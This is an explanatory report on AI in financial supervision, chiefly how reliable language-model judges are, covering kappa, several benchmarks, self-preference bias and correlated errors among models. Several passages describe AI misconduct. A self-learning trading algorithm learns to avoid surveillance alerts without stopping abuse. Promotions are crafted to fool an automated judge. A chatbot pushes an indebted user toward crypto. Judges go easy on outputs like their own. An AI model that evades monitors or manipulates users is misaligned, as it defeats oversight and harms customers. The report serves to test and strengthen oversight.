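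AI can produce an alert within seconds, but SEBI still needed people to examine the order records, estimate the gains and defend the reasoning. Chakraborty and Bhatia write that SEBI officials must review AI output and make sure that decisions can withstand legal scrutiny. If a new system doubles the number of alerts and the number of analysts stays the same, the analysts have half as much time for each alert, and the regulator may pursue the wrong cases more quickly.

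A system that compares today's trading with the past can also miss abuse that is new or has always been there. If traders had distorted the closing auction from its first day, the system would have treated the distortion as normal. People can make a similar mistake, but they can also ask whether a price makes sense. SEBI is still examining a 451-point fall just after the auction opened on 13 August. The fall was larger than any of the three rises SEBI described in detail, and nobody has yet explained it publicly.

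Traders can also adapt, because they know that regulators are watching and can learn from published enforcement orders what attracted attention. SEBI can't keep its reasons secret, because the firms it accuses need to know the case against them. Self-learning algorithms may adapt without anyone intending it. If a firm penalises its algorithm whenever the firm's surveillance system raises an alert, the algorithm may learn to avoid triggering alerts without stopping the abuse.

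A regulator can respond by updating its systems and keeping some checks unpredictable. It also needs information from outside the data. An employee who reports a manager's instructions, or a rival who complains about strange prices at the close, can start an investigation even when the anomaly score is low.

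## Experiments on how well AI judges apply rules

Researchers can test AI judges by writing cases, deciding the right answers in advance and counting how often a judge agrees with those answers. A supervisor investigating suspicious trading has a harder task, because it may never learn for certain what the trader intended. Three recent experiments, all small, have tested AI judges against known answers on financial promotions, compliance checklists and a Polish legal exam. Independent researchers ran the first two, and Poland's Public Procurement Office initiated the third, so none comes from a financial supervisor.

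### Why 80% agreement can be a poor result

Suppose an expert and an AI judge each assess the same 100 chatbot answers. Each finds 85 of them compliant, and they agree on 80.

| | Expert: compliant | Expert: non-compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: compliant | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Judge: non-compliant | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Two assessors who pass 85% of answers will agree most of the time by luck. The chance that both pass an answer is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, and the chance that both fail it is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. They would therefore agree on about 74.5% of the answers even if neither had read them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

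kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low score is warranted because the judge caught only five of the 15 faulty answers the expert found.

Kappa can also mislead when one verdict is very rare. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a study of AI that reads medical records, two AI judges each accepted just one of 83 answers from one version of the system. They evidently accepted different answers, so they agreed on the other 81, yet kappa was −0.01. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a milder case, where two judges missed the study's target kappa of 0.70 on one of five measures because the behaviour it measured was rare. Breaches of financial rules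 are often rare too, so a supervisor should ask for the full table of verdicts as well as the kappa.

### A benchmark for two of the FCA's principles

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested judges on two of the FCA's principle-based rules. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". The other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

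The benchmark, from August 2026, contains 168 invented promotions for cryptoassets. Of these, 100 are ordinary, 30 are reworded versions and 10 are borderline. Sarkar designed the other 28 to mislead an automated assessor without changing the correct verdict.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss:120b wrote the promotions from Sarkar's summaries of public FCA material. Sarkar told it which verdict each promotion should deserve and used that verdict as the correct answer. The same model then served as the main judge. Sarkar fixed the rubric before labelling anything, which made it harder to adjust the criteria to suit the results. But no outside expert checked the labels, so if the model wrote an acceptable promotion when asked for a misleading one, a judge that correctly passed it would be marked wrong.

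Sarkar argues that supervisors need judgments that are auditable, reproducible, calibrated and robust. The benchmark's four scores cover accuracy, calibration, robustness to rewording and robustness to deliberate manipulation. The benchmark also has a separate test for auditability, but no score for reproducibility.

| Result | "Fair, clear and not misleading" | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary promotions | 96% | 74% |
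| Accuracy, promotions designed to mislead | 92% | 27% |
| Kappa with a second judge, ordinary promotions | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Kappa with a second judge, reworded promotions | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Kappa with a second judge, promotions designed to mislead | 0.57 | 0.16 |

The judge did much better on the first rule, probably because whether a promotion is misleading depends mostly on its wording, whereas a good outcome also depends on who buys the product and what happens to them.

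The 74% understates how well the judge could tell better promotions from worse ones. Its scores would put a randomly chosen compliant promotion and a randomly chosen non-compliant one in the right order 98% of the time. Many of its errors came from where the pass mark was set, and a firm could correct those by moving it.

Sarkar's software could not read the judge's output for 7% to 16% of the ordinary promotions, and the accuracy figures exclude those cases. If they counted as failures, the 74% accuracy would fall to between 62% and 69%. A bank using such a judge would need to decide how to handle answers that get no verdict.

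### Whether a judge's confidence means anything

A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the promotions it rates as 90% likely to comply do comply. Sarkar measures this with expected calibration error, which groups promotions by the judge's stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of each group that complies.

Suppose a judge gives 60 promotions a 90% chance of complying and 42 of them (70%) comply, a gap of 20 percentage points. It gives another 40 promotions a 20% chance, and eight (20%) comply, so there is no gap. The average gap, weighted by the number of promotions, is 60% × 20 + 40% × 0 = 12 points, which researchers write as 0.12.

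Sarkar's judge started with an error of 0.22 to 0.27. Sarkar then used only 20 promotions with known answers to fit a curve that converts the judge's raw scores into more realistic probabilities. This reduced the error on the remaining promotions to between 0.04 and 0.10. A compliance department could use the corrected probabilities to decide which promotions to read first.

The correction works only for promotions similar to those used to fit the curve. A firm that calibrates its judge on ordinary savings products and then launches a complicated derivative will probably need to recalibrate the judge.

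### What happens when someone tries to mislead the judge

Sarkar reports that the judge remained relatively accurate on reworded promotions. Its accuracy in applying the Consumer Duty fell to 27% on the promotions designed to mislead, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The 27% figure rests on very few cases. With 28 promotions split between two rules, each rule has about 14, so 27% is probably four right out of 15, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. Even 52% is well below 74%, so the judge almost certainly got worse, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

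A second judge, Kimi K2.6, comes from a different developer. The two judges' verdicts on the misleading Consumer Duty promotions agreed little more than chance would predict (kappa 0.16). Sarkar concludes that the weakness lies in the model, not the test cases. However, a low kappa shows only that the judges disagreed, not which one was right.

The other methods ranked in almost the opposite order. Three simple text-similarity programs scored 50% on ordinary promotions, no better than chance, but 67% on the misleading Consumer Duty ones. A firm that chose its judge by ordinary accuracy alone would have chosen the one that did worst under attack. Sarkar recommends that anyone who deploys a judge report, for each rule, how often deliberate manipulation reverses the judge's verdicts.

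Newer models may be harder to mislead, but some evidence suggests they are still fragile. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its agreement with human annotators (kappa) was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones.

### Auditing a verdict and repeating it

Sarkar calls a verdict auditable if a regulator can trace it to particular pieces of evidence and contest them. A language model can write out its reasons, but nobody can calculate how much each reason contributed to the verdict.

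Sarkar therefore built an alternative called CECA. It compares a promotion with example statements that count for or against compliance, and combines the similarities using a formula. Anyone can delete an example and recalculate the score exactly. To test this, Sarkar deleted the most influential example for each promotion. In the better-performing version, this moved the score about ten times as much as deleting a random example did, and it changed the verdict in 4% of cases.

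CECA judged only 50% to 54% of ordinary promotions correctly, depending on the version. This is close to guessing, although a supervisor can find out exactly why it reached each verdict.

Sarkar also tried a combination in which simple software judged each promotion first and sent uncertain cases to the language model. Across both rules, the combination was right on 80% of ordinary promotions, compared with 85% for the language model alone. It saved little effort because the software sent 89% of the cases to the language model. Under the "fair, clear and not misleading" rule, the combination misjudged every promotion designed to mislead, because the software gave wrong verdicts with high confidence and so sent none of them to the language model.

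Sarkar used settings that reduce the model's randomness and published the prompts, raw responses and code so that other researchers can repeat the work. The study did not score reproducibility, which would have required running each promotion through the model several times and counting how often the verdict changed.

### Four small models and a checklist

GOVLLM is open-source software that monitors chatbots while people use them. An AI judge scores each reply, and the software can stop sending questions to a chatbot whose scores fall too low. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes the system and tests how well its judges work.

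The test, published in May 2026, has 49 cases, each with a user's question and a chatbot's reply. They cover transparency, human oversight, data privacy, manipulation and prompt injection, which is an attempt to take over a chatbot by slipping instructions into its input. For each case, the judge answers four yes-or-no questions. Dussert based the questions on the EU's AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and guidance from the French data protection and cybersecurity agencies.

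In one case, a user who has been unemployed for six months and is in debt asks about investing in cryptocurrency to recover quickly. The chatbot encourages the idea and warns that waiting may mean missing an opportunity. Dussert marks the reply as failing all four questions about manipulation.

The four judges are very small models that can run on a laptop, so a bank could use them without sending customers' data to an outside company. The results are little evidence of how the much larger commercial models would perform. Agreement is the share of yes-or-no answers that matched Dussert's.

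| Judge | Parameters | Original order | Reversed order | Mixed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 3.8 billion | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| gemma3:4b | 4 billion | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 1.7 billion | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| mistral:7b | 7 billion | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

The largest model did worst. With yes-or-no questions, 51.5% is about what a coin would achieve.

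### The order of the questions

Dussert put the same four questions to each judge in three different orders. The order shouldn't matter, but phi4-mini's agreement on data privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when Dussert shuffled the questions. Across 40 answers on ten cases, that is a drop from 31 right answers to 21. On transparency, gemma3:4b's agreement also fell by 25 percentage points.

These are the worst results for single criteria, each based on ten cases. The largest fall across all 49 was 11.2 points, for phi4-mini. Some results improved, and gemma3:4b did best overall with the mixed order.

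Reversing the questions slightly improved phi4-mini's score, so a firm that tested only that change would have wrongly concluded that the order was harmless. The simplest remedy is to ask each question separately, although that takes four requests to the model instead of one.

The order made no difference to mistral:7b, but this is weak evidence that it judges well, because a judge that answered "compliant" to every question would be just as stable. In earlier trials, Dussert found that small models tended to do roughly that when they had to answer true or false.

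Dussert puts the margin of error for a single criterion at about 15 percentage points either way, or closer to 30 after accounting for the relation between the four answers about each case. These scores are therefore too imprecise to use for choosing a judge for data privacy. The evidence that order matters is somewhat stronger, because the cases were the same each time. Any change in an answer came from either the new order or randomness in the model, and running the original order twice would show how much was randomness.

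Dussert also assigned each criterion to the model that did best on it. The resulting panel reached 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for phi4-mini alone. But Dussert chose and tested the panel on the same 49 cases, which inflates its score. Averaging the scores of all four models produced 61.8%, almost exactly the average judge's score.

Giving the judges five worked examples for each criterion seemed to help more. In a preliminary test on 44 cases, agreement rose by 11.8 points for gemma3:4b and 8.3 points for phi4-mini but did not improve for qwen3:1.7b.

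### Good reasons for a wrong answer

Some of Dussert's judges identified a violation in their written reasons but then marked the reply as compliant. Software can detect this contradiction without knowing the right answer, so a bank could easily check every verdict for it. Dussert's version searches each reason for words such as "missing" and "no", so it also raises false alarms when a judge praises a reply for having "no unexplained acronyms".

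A verdict can pass the check and still be wrong. In a separate set of tests, mistral:7b's reasons clearly supported its scores 92.7% of the time, the best result of the four. A compliance officer would have found its explanations coherent, but its checklist answers were right only about half the time.

The answers counted as correct are open to argument too, because Dussert wrote them alone. One reply summarises a bank's annual report and ends by saying that the bank "expects 4-6% growth". Dussert marks it as failing to separate facts from forecasts. A reasonable lawyer might say that the word "expects" identifies the figure as a forecast, but an AI judge that agreed would lose a mark.

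### An AI examiner in Poland

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the exam that qualifies lawyers to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. A committee of official examiners supplied the reference marks.

In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment on a case. To pass, they need at least 50 marks out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The committee marked the models' judgments by its usual standards. The researchers then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, mark the same judgments. They gave it eight criteria from official documents, the maximum mark for each, and the correct legal analysis.

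| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee: total | GPT-4o: total | Committee: use of law (out of 30) | GPT-4o: use of law (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o would have given each a very good pass. They nearly agreed on language, where GPT-4o gave every judgment 8 out of 10 and the committee gave two of them 7. Most of the gap came from the marks for use of law and analysis of the facts, which accounted for 28 and 22 marks of the 51-mark difference on GPT-4.1's judgment.

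The committee found irrelevant and non-existent legal provisions, and all three judgments got the number of adjudicators wrong. The committee admitted that the writing looked convincing at first. An investment recommendation could also be well written but cite a rule that doesn't exist.

An AI judge that is too generous by the same amount every time can still be useful, because researchers can subtract the excess. But GPT-4o gave its highest mark to Claude's judgment, which the committee ranked second, and its highest and lowest marks were only five apart, compared with 29 for the committee. Moving the pass mark would not have helped much here, though it could have corrected many of the errors in Sarkar's Consumer Duty test.

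Three judgments on a single case are a tiny sample, and Karp and colleagues tested only one judge. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, because rules on the secrecy of exam questions prevented blind marking. This may have made the examiners harsher, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of 51, 60 and 77 marks, and an examiner can check whether a legal provision exists without knowing who cited it.

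Language models did far better on narrower questions. On 101 cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether an appellant had notified the public body. As with the 80% agreement above, this accuracy could be misleading. Only 4% of the appeals in the data were late, for example, so a program that always answered "on time" would be right 96% of the time.

### Tests with stronger models

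Models newer than GPT-4o have agreed with experts more closely. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compared ten leading models of 2025 with legal experts on 120 pieces of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, including credit-scoring systems. A language model wrote the documents, and the researchers steered about two-thirds of them towards breaking an article of the EU AI Act. Three people with legal training, drawn from a team of six, scored each document from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply. The researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three scores.

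The study measured agreement between the AI judges and the experts with quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. If the experts gave a 5, a judge that gave a 1 was penalised 16 times as heavily as one that gave a 4. The results ranged from 0.62 for o3-mini to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was within one point of the experts on all but seven documents. These figures look better than an ordinary kappa would, because near misses are penalised so lightly.

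Several models were too lenient. o3-mini gave 54.2% of the documents a higher score than the experts did, and only 1.7% a lower one. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", its bias shrank but its agreement with the experts got worse. An instruction to be strict can lower the scores of good documents as well as bad ones.

The best recent test of a frontier model comes from military planning. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GPT-5.6 to mark planning documents against detailed pass-or-fail requirements. Four qualified planners marked 190 of the same items. The model's kappa with the planners' majority verdict was 0.54, while the planners' average kappa with one another was 0.43.

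On this task, the judge was roughly as good as another planner. Adding it to the panel as a fifth member barely changed the panel's overall kappa, which went from 0.42 to 0.41. The judge agreed with the majority more often than the planners agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it beat them. A majority verdict smooths out individual mistakes, so any one planner would probably also agree with the majority more often than with a single colleague.

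The experts had already done much of the difficult work by breaking each task into requirements that a judge could check without reading the background documents. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues still had to correct 13 requirements after the trial because their pass and fail answers were reversed. The HKMA's sample rubric for stereotyping was ambiguous in a similar way. For a supervisor, writing 50 clear requirements for a "good outcome" may be harder than finding a model to apply them.

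*EADC* (2026) covers a subject closer to financial compliance but checks its judge less extensively. One legal expert scored 36 responses, and the judge's scores were only 0.026 higher on average. The paper also reports small errors and strong correlations, and concludes that the judge is a reliable substitute for human marking. With only one expert, though, it is impossible to tell how closely a second would have agreed with the first.

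### Using scores as evidence

Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues at Prometeia, a company that helps financial institutions validate AI, argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (July 2026) that a judge's scores should be used as diagnostic evidence and should not be enough on their own to approve a system. If a bank's chatbot scores low for factual support, for example, the bank should check whether the chatbot is finding the right documents. The paper is based on its writers' experience and reports no new experiment.

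One recommendation is to anchor a judge to human ratings. For example, a bank might have staff mark 200 chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and then give the same answers to the judge. Suppose the staff fail half of the answers that the judge scores 4. The bank then can't treat a 4 from this judge as a pass, even if the rubric defines it as one. It can raise the threshold or have people read every answer that scores 4.

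Anchors matter most when a bank replaces the AI model it uses as a judge. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how strongly chatbots warned investors. Their scores moved together closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.92, but Claude's were about a third of a point lower. This difference hardly affects a ranking of chatbots, but if a fixed threshold determines which replies a compliance department has to read, it could noticeably change how many there are.

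Payzun and colleagues would also keep the judge on a fixed version, record its prompts and use several different judges where possible. The human ratings are necessary because different judges can still make the same mistake. When the judges disagree strongly, Payzun and colleagues want the bank to send the case to an expert instead of averaging the scores.

### When the experts disagree

Human ratings are a less reliable benchmark when the raters disagree. In the study by Marino and colleagues, the experts disagreed most about a credit-scoring system's risk management, which one expert rated 1 and two rated 5. The median is 5, so a model that finds nothing wrong scores better on the benchmark than one that agrees with the first expert.

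A judge's results can vary widely depending on which expert answers they are compared with, so a company selling the judge could truthfully report only the most favorable figure. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study in which a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Experts may disagree simply because one of them missed a paragraph, which a second reading would fix, or because some are stricter than others. Marino and colleagues found that two of their annotators leaned strongly in opposite directions, and that leaving them out raised the experts' agreement from 0.65 to 0.79 on a scale similar to kappa. They kept both annotators because removing people after seeing the results would have made the experts look more united than they were. A bank could reduce such differences by having its reviewers mark some cases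 together and discuss their disagreements before they start.

In the remaining cases, careful experts understand the facts but still read the rule differently. A bank should leave these cases out of the judge's accuracy score because they have no agreed answer. It can use them instead to test whether the judge refers the case to a person or gives a confident verdict.

Dussert suggests using disagreement between AI judges to find such cases automatically, but has not yet tested this. Judges may disagree because one of them is poor, and they may agree about something lawyers would dispute. Sarkar's two judges gave identical verdicts on the borderline Consumer Duty promotions, but there were too few to prove much.

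More testing will not settle whether the credit-scoring system deserved a 1 or a 5, because the experts had the same document and the same article of the AI Act, and a better model would have nothing more to work from. An authority responsible for the rule could say which reading it will enforce, subject to the courts. If it published the case with its reasons, every firm could add the case to the set of answers it uses to check its AI judge.

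## When the judge makes the same mistakes as the system it judges

A judge that catches 90% of the faulty answers in a test may catch far fewer of a particular chatbot's faulty answers. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer and the judge accepts it because the judge makes the same mistake, the two have made a shared error, and the judge's score will look normal.

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. One judge misses 10% of the wrong answers. Another misses 60%, because it shares the fault that caused most of them. Both judges wrongly flag 5% of the correct answers.

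| | Judge that misses 10% | Judge that misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 450 | 200 |
| Sound answers flagged | 475 | 475 |
| Total flags | 925 | 675 |
| Wrong answers passed | 50 | 300 |
| Share of all answers wrong and undetected | 0.5% | 3% |

The second judge lets through six times as many wrong answers. It also raises fewer flags, so a manager who looked only at the number of flags would think the chatbot was safer.

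Adding another judge helps a great deal if its misses are unrelated to the first one's. If each judge missed 10% of the 500 wrong answers, about five would get past both. But two judges that shared the chatbot's fault could still let through all 300.

### Where shared errors come from

A bank may build its chatbot and its judge on the same base model, a general-purpose language model that the bank adapts with instructions or further training. If the base model has wrongly learned that the government guarantees a certain type of bond, the chatbot may repeat the error to customers and the judge may not flag it.

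Using a different base model for the judge doesn't fully prevent shared mistakes, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Suppose a government cuts a tax allowance from £6,000 to £3,000 after thousands of websites have explained the old figure. Two models from competing companies could both keep giving £6,000.

The chatbot and the judge are also more likely to make the same mistakes if they come from the same supplier. The supplier may train several models with the same methods, which could bias them all towards confident answers. One update could also introduce the same fault into both the chatbot and the judge on the same day.

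A judge built on the chatbot's own model can still be useful. Some errors are random slips, which the model may not repeat when it judges the answer. The bank can also give the judge the current tax table, so it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. The errors most likely to get through are those the model makes consistently and that the documents don't correct.

### Preferring its own answers

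Researchers have found three effects that can make a judge too lenient. The judge may favour its own answers, favour answers from models similar to it, or be unable to tell that an answer is wrong.

The evidence on the first effect is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how AI judges ranked their own medical answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. On one set of questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so a bank can't rely on that to fix it.

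However, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most. The two studies measured the bias differently, and a bank would have to test its own judge to find out whether that model favours its own output or marks it down.

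Self-preference is also the easiest effect to avoid, since the bank can use a different model as the judge.

### Preferring similar models

Changing the model may not be enough, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Without an answer key, the judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether each answer was right.

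The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure how similar each model was to each judge. Like kappa, their similarity measure removes the agreement expected by chance. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model scored higher than the smaller Qwen model, 51% to 41%.

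The average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was 0.84, which overstates the bias because accurate models tend to resemble a good judge and also deserve higher marks. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. That is still substantial, but it doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

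*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference based on model family. It compared scores for answers from three models, after removing differences that human raters or unrelated judges also saw. None of the three families got a measurable advantage from its own judges. This may be compatible with the result from Goel and colleagues, because they measured overlapping mistakes, and models from different families can make the same mistakes.

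### Missing the same facts

A judge that favors no system will still pass a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models to measure how often this might happen.

On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which would raise agreement even between models that had nothing in common. This is just as much of a problem for a judge, which may accept a wrong answer because it is plausible.

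Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the correct ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the judge gets those 60 right and another 20. Both get the remaining 20 wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as correct and gives the chatbot a score of 72% instead of 60%.

The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A bank that upgrades its chatbot but keeps an old judge could therefore see the chatbot's score fall even though its answers have improved.

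AI models also tend to make the same mistakes when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The study puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable for both humans and models, because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

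Better models don't seem to solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models. The models in both studies are now old, but a test of newer ones gave a similar result.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

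If two judges have the same error rate, a simple formula gives the chance that the second is wrong when the first is:

chance of repeating an error = error rate + correlation × (1 − error rate)

If two models each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the chance that one errs on a case the other got wrong is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. If their errors were unrelated, it would be 8%. The 60% miss rate in the invented example is therefore plausible, although Hossain and colleagues compared judges with one another rather than with a chatbot.

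Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share a mistake. Each of the three judges was marked wrong on only about 32 of the 400 pairs, so a dozen bad reference answers would noticeably raise the correlation. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that systematic mistakes in the labels could distort their estimates.

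The correlation can also show how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The three leading models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each. Their average correlation was 0.21, so the panel is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. These numbers measure how much independent information the votes contain, not how often the majority will be right.

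In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) got an even lower figure, about 2.2 effective votes from nine judges in seven model families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items. Independent judges of this quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer, but these did on 29 of the 319, or about 9%. It would be an understandable mistake for a compliance officer to stop checking an answer because nine AI judges had passed it.

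Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable readings of a sentence. But this disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. More sophisticated ways of counting votes closed at most 11% of the gap across the tasks Kohli tested.

### A small number of suppliers

A bank that wants an independent judge has few suppliers to choose from. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, lists concentration among AI suppliers as a vulnerability and says authorities are at an early stage in monitoring it. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the board's warning that firms must often choose between the leading models and no generative AI at all.

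In the fourth Bank of England and FCA survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that UK firms considered most important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported. The top three had 44% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), but the two surveys are not strictly comparable.

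Supervisors often use AI from the same companies as the firms they supervise. For the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed firms and 130 regulatory authorities around the world. OpenAI was the most common supplier of base models to both groups, used by 76% of firms and 48% of regulators. If those choices were unrelated, a randomly chosen firm and a randomly chosen regulator would both use OpenAI about 36% of the time. They might use different OpenAI models, or use them for tasks unrelated to supervision. But a supervisor that wanted to check a firm's chatbot with an independent model would first have to find out which model the chatbot used.

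A bank could buy a chatbot from one company and a judge from another and still end up with two nearly identical models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Asking suppliers which base model they use is a first step. According to The Paypers, the FCA expects firms to understand how concentrated their suppliers are, including any reliance on a single model. But a supplier may refuse to answer, and even a full answer wouldn't show whether two models with different origins make the same mistakes.

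Regulators seem more worried about concentration than firms are. In the survey by Garvey and colleagues, 43% of regulators and 28% of firms were concerned about it. This makes sense, because a firm that chooses the most popular model may be choosing the best one available, while the risk that many firms will fail together falls on the whole market.

### What happens if every firm uses the same judge

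A judge used by many firms could make them behave more alike, even if their chatbots are different. Suppose share prices fall by 10% and thousands of customers ask whether they should sell. One bank's chatbot explains the case for waiting, another asks when the customer will need the money, and a third describes how to move into cash. If the judge gives the third answer the highest score for clarity, the other two banks may adjust their chatbots to give similar answers. More customers would then sell at the same time, although no bank had decided to encourage this.

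Uniformity is good when a question has one right answer. For example, every bank should state the same tax allowance, and a common judge would help a supervisor compare the banks. Uniformity becomes a problem when several answers are acceptable or when the judge is wrong.

Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in recruitment. Each employer used a language model to rank CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all 20 used one identical ranking, 75% would get none.

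Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so employers were right to turn them down. In a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, Kim and colleagues also found a benefit when all employers used the same model. The people who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the strongest candidates had several offers to choose from.

An employer that rejects one applicant gives the job to another, but a lender that refuses a good borrower doesn't have to lend to someone else. Suppose 20 lenders use the same AI judge to review their models' decisions, and it wrongly treats irregular income as a sign of fraud. All 20 could then turn away the same self-employed applicant. If the lenders used different judges, she would have a better chance of finding a lender that looked at her accounts properly.

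The Financial Stability Board considers correlations across markets and dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to monitor, partly because authorities lack data. A supervisor that examined the 20 lenders one at a time might find each lender's process sensible and not notice that they had all refused the same people.

### Finding a judge that fails differently

Buying the judge from a different supplier, as is usually advised, avoids the most obvious links between the two systems, such as a shared update. But Hossain and colleagues found that it made little difference to how closely the errors of leading models were correlated. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three models from Google.

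The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five smaller, weaker open models. Adding those five to a panel of six leading models raised its effective size from 1.9 judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% against 68% for those three.

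A bank could use the small models to decide which answers a person should read, instead of giving the models a vote. They were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would send many sound answers for review.

Using a different type of AI as the judge may not do much to prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two "decision models", which are cheaper and faster than language models at applying a rubric. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not determine whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the rubric or disagreement among the human raters. If the rubric is the cause, replacing the judge won't fix the errors.

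Simple rule checks don't depend on a language model's training. A program can compare the interest rate in a chatbot's answer with the rate in the bank's product database, and it will catch a wrong figure however plausible the sentence sounds. But it can't assess whether a savings account suits a customer who may need the money next month. It can also share an error with the chatbot if both use the same database and somebody has entered the wrong rate.

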